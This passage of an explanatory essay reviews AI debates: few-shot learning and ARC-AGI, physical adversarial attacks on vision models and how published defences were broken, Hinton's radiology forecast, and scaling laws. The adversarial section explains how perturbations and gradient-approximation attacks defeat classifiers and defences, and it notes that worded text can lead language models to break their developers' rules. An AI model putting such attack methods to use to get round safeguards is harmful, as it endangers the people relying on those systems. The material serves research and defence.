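Prompts like the shop's don't show that a model has learned a new category, either. GPT-3's training text included many mentions of payments and deliveries, and the three examples mainly showed it which labels to use. The Omniglot test was stricter because its characters were new to everyone who took it.

### How much learning came before the examples

Nearly all of a language model's training comes before the examples in its prompt. GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times as many words as a child hears. The adults who took the Omniglot test had also spent years looking at things and drawing them, and Lake and colleagues insist that people never learn from scratch. The disagreement is now largely about how much earlier experience a learner needs and what kind.

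The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, test how well models learn language from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers assess its grasp of grammar and meaning. Griffiths and colleagues judged in 2025 that networks trained on this amount of language still lack strong symbolic abilities. If they are right, broad training is enough without a special method only when it covers far more than a child encounters.

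People and networks may also learn different things from the same examples. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) had both play a game on a grid of 49 covered tiles, where the goal was to uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed a simple rule, such as symmetry. Four of the eight rules came from tasks that Minsky and Papert had used against perceptrons. Other boards had nearly the same statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles matched, but did not follow the rule.

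People did better on the boards with rules, though their only training was a short explanation. Networks trained by meta-learning did slightly better on the boards without rules. Kumar and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that people look for the rule, while such networks learn the statistics that go with it. Their networks were small and learned only this game, so the result may not apply to large language models.

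The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can find an unfamiliar rule. François Chollet, who published the first set in 2019, argued that enough training can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. Each of his original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

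In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments instead of grids, was nearly perfect. That result makes it hard to argue that large neural networks can't learn an unfamiliar task quickly. But the benchmark limits only what a system sees of each new task, not how much it has practised beforehand, and the efficiency part of Chollet's objection was about that earlier practice.

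## Whether deliberately altered inputs are a real and lasting weakness

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that an image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. An input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". Language models have a similar weakness, since carefully worded text can lead them to break their developers' rules.

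Researchers agreed that deliberately altered digital images could fool neural networks. They disagreed about whether the alterations would work on a real object in front of a moving camera, whether any defence could stop them, and why networks have this weakness.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple classifier works like a perceptron, giving each pixel value xᵢ a weight wᵢ and answering "cat" if the weighted total is above zero. An attacker may change each value by at most a small amount ε. The best plan is to raise the values that have positive weights and lower those that have negative ones. Every change then pushes the total the same way, and it rises by

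ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture a "cat" if the total is above zero. If every number is changed by ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps of brightness on a screen, in whichever direction raises the total, each change adds only about 0.0003, but together they add 0.96. A picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.46 and is labelled a "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

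| Numbers in the picture | Typical shift from random changes | Shift from deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| 150,528 | 0.12 | 47 |

The second row is for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

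A neural network is almost linear over a short enough distance, even though it isn't linear overall. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the approximation as g(x′) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(x′ − x). Here g is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the network's error, and ∇g is its slope with respect to each pixel. Backpropagation can calculate these slopes just as it does for weights. The attacker then uses the signs of the slopes in place of the signs of the weights in the cat example.

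### The stop signs of 2017

An attacker who alters a digital image controls every pixel value the network receives. If the attacker alters a real object instead, distance, angle and lighting also affect those values. In July 2017 Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois argued that these effects would largely protect self-driving cars from such attacks.

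In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene. They printed the pictures and photographed them from two distances. YOLO detected the signs altered by one attack 45% as often as unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got the signs wrong, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames. They suggested that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

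The 96% is less reassuring than it looks, because at 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had few detections to prevent. Distance also didn't always weaken an attack. With a coarser pattern designed to fool a classifier, YOLO's relative detection rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres.

A bigger limitation was that nobody had designed these patterns to keep working when the viewing distance changed. Lu and colleagues knew this, and on this point they were much more cautious than their paper's title. They asked whether anyone could "construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions", and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

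OpenAI answered within a week. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) first confirmed the Illinois finding by showing that enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then made a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled a desktop computer at many sizes and angles. Quartz reported that the work had taken five days. Ian Goodfellow of Google, who did much of the early research on adversarial examples, told the site that even the Illinois results showed the patterns interfering with the detector. Forsyth said that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

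Athalye's method searches for one pattern that fools the classifier on average over many random sizes, angles and lighting conditions, and it penalises visible change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended it to solid objects by simulating how a coloured surface looks from different sides. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints.

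| Classifier's answer (%) | Turtle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| The label the researchers had chosen | 82 | 59 |
| Some other wrong label | 16 | 31 |
| The correct label | 2 | 10 |

The classifier had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally needs larger changes to work over a wider range of views.

The turtle settled the July question for classifiers, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the scene before labelling it. The Illinois group argued this next. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, had described stickers and posters that made classifiers misread stop signs from a range of distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai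 and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on the rival group's images and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues thought cropping explained why the altered signs fooled a classifier but not a detector. Evtimov's group had cut each sign out of the picture and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector draws its own box around the sign, rather inaccurately, so the pattern's position within the box varies. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could fool a detector. They left open whether such patterns could exist, and called finding them or ruling them out an important challenge. Evtimov's group had sent them full-resolution videos and commented on a draft.

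Two months later, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), met the challenge themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They searched for a pattern that would lower a detector's score for "stop sign" across frames from many videos. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector on a single image, but fooling it across many views took a large one. After printing, two of their three patterns fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, the most extreme, did better but only in some settings. The detector found a bright print of this third sign in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, compared with 29 of 35 for a smaller ordinary sign, but it found the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames against the sky at close range. Covering just part of the sign with a pattern hardly ever worked.

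Like Jitendra Malik with R-CNN, they had produced the evidence against their own side. They had also been partly right, because they still couldn't fool a detector from many views with a change that nobody would notice. They suggested that the way a detector draws a box acts as a natural defence.

Other groups found much the same. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also reported that the earlier stickers weren't enough to fool detectors, but presented new ones that made a detector miss a stop sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) described signs that fooled a detector but that a person would probably notice and still read as stop signs. The dispute is therefore partly settled. People can make real objects that fool detectors, as the original sceptics accepted, but nobody in this exchange showed that an inconspicuous change would fool them reliably on the road.

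### Why defences kept failing

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. It shows the network altered images during training, along with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for weights θ that give

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the error, and δ is any change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. The inner step plays the attacker and the outer step trains the network to resist. Searching for a new attack on every image makes each training step roughly nine times as expensive.

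Other defences changed the network or cleaned up the image before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on obscured gradients.

An attacker normally finds a damaging change by following the slope of the network's error. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it, a very small change usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and the attacker has nothing to follow. But the images that the network gets wrong still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the slope with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. Some of the seven defences added randomness instead. Athalye and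 colleagues overcame this by averaging over the random variations, as they had averaged over the turtle's viewpoints.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested seven defences that relied on obscured gradients, and broke six completely and one partly. In four cases, the network's accuracy under attack fell to zero. Adversarial training did not rely on obscured gradients, and the better of the two versions tested still classified 47% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

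The inventors of the broken defences had tested them against attacks that failed. Such a failure can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and someone who has just invented a defence has little reason to look hard for weaknesses in the attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. A defence therefore needs testing by people who study how it works and then design an attack specifically for it. The Illinois group's first paper had the same weakness, since it judged the danger by testing attacks that nobody had adapted to a moving camera.

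Some results can show that a test is weak. If an attacker may change an image without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with another one. If some attacks still fail, the attack method is faulty. An attack that takes many small steps should also do at least as well as one that takes a single large step.

A mathematical proof avoids this problem, at a price. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the theorem: no change smaller than R can alter that answer, where

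R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that allows a change of about three brightness steps in each, compared with eight in the usual CIFAR-10 test. The guarantee holds against every attack whose size is within R, but a bold sticker would far exceed that limit.

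### Bugs or features

By the late 2010s there were two leading explanations of why small changes fool networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. They behave too much like the simple cat classifier, so tiny changes in thousands of pixels add up. Andrew Ilyas, one of the turtle's makers, and his colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that do help predict the label, though people don't notice them and a small change can erase or reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns along with everything else.

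Their main experiment tested whether the small changes mean anything beyond the network they fool:

1. They altered a photograph of, say, a dog very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", and did the same throughout the training set with other randomly chosen labels.
3. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels alone. To a person, most of the labels would look plainly wrong.
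4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The second network did far better than guessing on real photographs of cats, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in those photographs. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats. This helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns.

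The experiment is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that attacks can exploit them. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and it doesn't refute the linear explanation. That explanation is about how small changes add up, and it could be true whether or not the patterns mean anything. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the weakness is a fault in how networks calculate or a result of training them to use whatever predicts the label.

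*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a newer, geometric explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured how many independent directions images can vary in while a network still confidently labels them "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one category vary in only about 20. If the region of images labeled "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had regions with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts.

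The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between networks and people. Salvatore and colleagues used ordinary photographs to represent the images people would call a cat, but people would also recognise a cat in a photograph with almost any pattern of faint noise added. A correlation across 18 networks also can't show whether the extra dimensions cause the weakness or just accompany it.

### Robustness in 2026

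Researchers now compare defended networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. For each set of photographs, the table lists the network that best resists attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Accuracy (%) | Under attack | On unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
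|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks fail almost completely under attack, the accuracy of defended networks has risen from 47% in the 2018 study to 75%. But defended networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary networks have newer designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or similar design, the defended ones were still less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not include later progress.

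Making networks larger has reduced the weakness but not removed it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy on altered images from CIFAR-10. They predicted that with more compute, accuracy would level off near 90%, and estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The forecast assumes the same training methods, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

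People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images in a small trial. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the mistakes and concluded that about a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. An attack on a robust network can change a small, blurry image of a horse enough that people no longer call it a horse. A perfect score would therefore require agreeing with wrong labels, and networks are closer to human performance than they appear on the leaderboard.

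Networks that learn from images paired with text are vulnerable too. Salvatore and colleagues found the same oversized regions in CLIP, a widely used network of this kind, even for a gibberish caption. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to process the image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that such a system inherits the weakness from its image network. Replacing that network with one trained on a very large set of altered images and their captions helped a lot. Adversarially training the whole system made it worse if its image network was ordinary. The study used a small open model with about seven billion weights, so its results don't show how well the largest commercial models of late 2026 resist attack.

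Networks that resist small changes can also still see images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust networks to generate 1,008 images, each of which two of the networks confidently labeled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people only about half the time on the images where it was one of the pair. An average of about half was unavoidable, because each person's choice could match only one network in the pair. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

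### What happens in a complete driving system

A car may still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in some frames. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that the stop-sign attack was an odd thing to fear, because anyone who wants to hide a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers must make cars cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating the stop sign as the main danger, but it is weaker against attacks that add something false to the scene. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports an experiment in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

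Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the stop-sign attack on a complete system. They printed altered signs from earlier research, filmed them from a real road, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and braking. The most effective sign made its detector fail 71% of the time on average. Yet the car never ran a stop sign in ten trials at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

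The attacks worked at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 miles per hour, it needed about 15 metres to brake. One of the altered signs cut detection sharply beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it 90% of the time, so the car had registered the sign before it needed to brake. The Illinois group made nearly the same argument in July 2017, saying that a car sees a sign many times and needs to recognize it in only some of them.

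As in 2017, the argument held only for attacks that had not been designed to overcome it. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop, and the rate of violations rose by around 70%. These results came from simulations with one set of driving software, and a commercial car might also have a map that shows the stop sign.

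## Whether AI would replace radiologists within five years

Geoffrey Hinton was right in 2012 that neural networks could recognize objects in photographs, and he later expected the same kind of network to replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told an audience in November 2016. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him at greater length and includes a hedge that people usually leave out: "It might be 10 years."

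The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback from the other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that programs would do the diagnostic reading from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice had some logic because training a radiologist in the United States takes ten or eleven years after college, so someone who started medical school in 2016 would finish at about the end of Hinton's longer deadline. But the advice followed from the prediction only if radiologists do little besides read scans and hospitals would not order many more scans once reading got cheaper.

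### The radiologists' reply

The radiologists Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland and Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic debated the question that same month at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), Siegel predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years. Erickson was much more optimistic about AI. He thought deep learning could probably write reports on mammograms (breast X-rays) and chest X-rays within five years, and on most scans within 15 to 20 years, but he also called the fear of replacement an oversimplification of what radiologists do.

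Siegel's best argument drew on the history of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which had existed for about 25 years. Diagnostic Imaging's *For Radiology’s Future, Look to its Past* reports that he cited a survey in which 89% of mammogram readers always used the software, but 62% rarely or never changed their minds because of it. However, that software relied on hand-designed features, so its record was weaker evidence about neural networks that learn their own features.

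Siegel added more arguments in a second debate in May 2017, which Ridley's *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?* describes in detail. There are more than 20,000 diseases, and he thought replacing a radiologist would take thousands of narrow programs, each with its own collection of labelled scans. He also asked whom a patient would sue after a mistake, and brought up adversarial examples. He had once offered to wash the car of the first developer whose program could find the adrenal glands more consistently than an eight-year-old with 15 minutes' training, and he didn't think anyone had succeeded yet.

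On one point, Siegel was wrong. He doubted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the resources to approve even a few of these programs, but by October 2024, according to The New Republic, it had approved nearly 1,000 medical devices that use AI, at least 76% of them for radiology.

### How well programs read mammograms

Much of the best evidence on Hinton's prediction comes from breast screening, where doctors take huge numbers of similar images and later learn which women had cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google program on old mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service. The program flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors found within 39 months of the scan, compared with 43.7% for the first person who had read the scans. Both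 figures are low because many of the cancers were found only years after the scan. The program also wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the first reader, a difference within the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Google's researchers reported in 2020 that an earlier system did at least as well as British and American radiologists. So for this one task, Hinton's prediction about accuracy was roughly right, including its timing.

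Old scans can't show what happens to patients when doctors use a program. The main evidence on that is a Swedish trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to check.

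The AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard one, and cut the reading work by 44%. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which tend to be more aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did, since the data fit anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The AI procedure caught 80.5% of cancers and the standard one 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

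MASAI's very good results show that a program can do most of the second reader's work. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not compare a program with a radiologist.

A Spanish trial came closer to Hinton's claim. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a program passed low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers also had every scan read in the standard way for comparison. The AI procedure cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it led to 14.8% more women being called back for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit. Since both numbers rose by about the same proportion, a woman called back under the AI procedure was about as likely to have cancer as one called back under standard reading.

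| Country | Women | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 105,934 | Randomised | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Spain | 31,301 | Same scans read both ways | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Germany | 463,094 | Not randomised | 6.7 | 5.7 |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the German figures, which come from ordinary practice. They deserve less weight than their size suggests because the women were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

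### What happened at new hospitals

A program can do well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans and much worse at others. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

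The network had probably learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the institution from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then varied how common pneumonia was at each institution in the training data. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the institutions it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training institutions but not in Indiana.

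Kelly and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in 2023, when they ran Google's program alongside the usual readers at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using scans from around 2016. The program flagged 11.3% of women for recall in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked scans by risk as well as before, so a new threshold helped, though it continued to flag 10% at one service. Someone has to notice and correct such a shift, and a small hospital may not have anyone who can.

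It is also not clear that the problem is fading. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of programs reading mammograms without a radiologist and found an average AUC of 0.890. But they estimated that a new study could plausibly find an AUC between 0.731 and 0.960, and more recent studies did not report better results. They concluded that programs should assist radiologists, not replace them, although their search ended in December 2025, before the Spanish trial came out.

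### Jobs, pay and training posts

Hinton's advice has held up much worse than his prediction. Gans quotes US figures that the writer Deena Mousa collected. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose roughly 35% over the same decade, so most of that increase was inflation, but pay would hardly have kept up with prices if demand for radiologists had collapsed.

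The Mayo Clinic, where Erickson worked, employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One famous hospital may not be typical, but the same article also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years.

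The shortage of radiologists continued in 2026, though some of the evidence people cite for it is about technologists, who take the scans that radiologists read. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size should have. That mainly shows that demand for scans is high.

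Hinton's remark may have made the shortage slightly worse. Siegel said in 2016 that two trainees had emailed him to ask whether they should quit. A radiologist in training who wrote for The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. These are anecdotes, and the record number of training posts suggests that any effect on hospitals' plans was small.

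### Why better reading did not remove the jobs

The simplest explanation for why AI has not replaced radiologists is that programs have not taken over much of the reading. Mousa points out that most programs look for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. In 2024, The New Republic's writer had only one rudimentary AI package on his workstation. This explanation has solid evidence behind it and, together with the programs' failures at new hospitals, accounts for a good deal of the outcome.

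Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Mousa, and much of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. These other tasks explain why the profession wouldn't vanish, but not why it grew. If programs did all the diagnosis and the other work stayed in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists, and the number of scans would have to rise by half to keep everyone employed.

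Hinton now emphasises that kind of growth in demand. If reading scans gets cheaper, hospitals can afford more of them, and radiologists stay busy. This is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the common explanations. An ageing population also needs more scans, and Jones blames ageing for some of the pressure in the Bay Area. Reading has probably not become much cheaper either, since radiologists' pay has outpaced inflation.

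Law and liability matter for programs that would work alone. The NHS requires two human readers for every mammogram, so it could not adopt Google's program as a second reader without changing its rules. Mousa reports that American developers need new approval whenever they retrain a model, and that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. Nobody has measured how many jobs these rules have preserved. The rules have not stopped the FDA from approving hundreds of programs that assist radiologists.

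### What Hinton says now

Hinton has revised the prediction several times. In 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His interpretation of his earlier words is generous, since advice to stop training radiologists is about the whole profession.

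Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job just interpreting scans. He also said he hadn't thought of the remark as a public statement and remembered making it in a lecture at a hospital. Gans, who links to a video of the moment, remembers Hinton sharing a stage with Sutton and Bengio, so Hinton may have had another occasion in mind.

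Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists. The dispute is partly settled. Hinton concedes that he was wrong about the five-year timeline and about the profession, but it is still unclear whether AI will do most of the reading.

### What would reopen the question

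Even the ten-year version of the prediction expired in November 2026. A prediction can miss its deadline and still come true later, as early ones about computer chess did, and some evidence from 2026 supports the direction of Hinton's prediction. The Spanish trial let a program clear most scans alone. In September, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, described an expert-level, general-purpose imaging system from a paper just published in *Science*. Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Zhejiang developed the system. If such a system works reliably at hospitals that had no part in developing it, Siegel's argument that replacing a radiologist would take thousands of narrow programs will no longer hold.

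Stronger evidence would be a randomised trial in which a program makes the final decision on many kinds of scan, at hospitals new to it, and patients do at least as well as with radiologists. Even then, jobs would not be seriously at risk until health services dropped their rules requiring human readers. Hinton's advice would start to look right only if hospitals cut training posts while the number of scans kept rising.

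Sweden may provide an early indication. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI for mammograms. Breast radiologists are scarce there, so the time AI saves will probably go first to their backlog, and any effect on hiring would come later.

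## How to divide computing power between model size and data

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large language model on a modest amount of text, or a smaller model on much more. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a formula for balancing model size against data, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a rival one. Both groups expected larger training runs to keep producing better models, which many critics doubted. The two groups disagreed about a single exponent, and because each had published a value for it, an experiment could show which value was closer to correct.

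### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters N (essentially its weights), the number of tokens D in its training text, and the compute C. Researchers usually measure the error as the loss, the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08.

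For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, so training costs

C ≈ 6ND.

With C fixed, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. If C is the computing power used for training, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of data in proportion to C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

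In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. They got 0.50 by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, 0.49 by finding the best size at each of nine compute levels, and 0.46 by fitting a formula for the loss to all the runs. They concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate.

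| Increase in compute | Kaplan: size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: size | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Suppose a laboratory has a good model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and then gets ten times the compute. It should train a model with 5.4 billion parameters on 37 billion tokens under Kaplan's exponent, or one with 3.2 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens under Hoffmann's. The difference is modest after one tenfold increase but large after three.

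Laboratories had mostly followed Kaplan. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their formulas would eventually contradict each other, because the amount of data grew too slowly to allow the losses the formulas predicted. They expected this to happen at or before about 9 × 10²³ operations, an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Training Gopher took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so by then laboratories were using the formulas near the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected them to fail.

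### Chinchilla against Gopher

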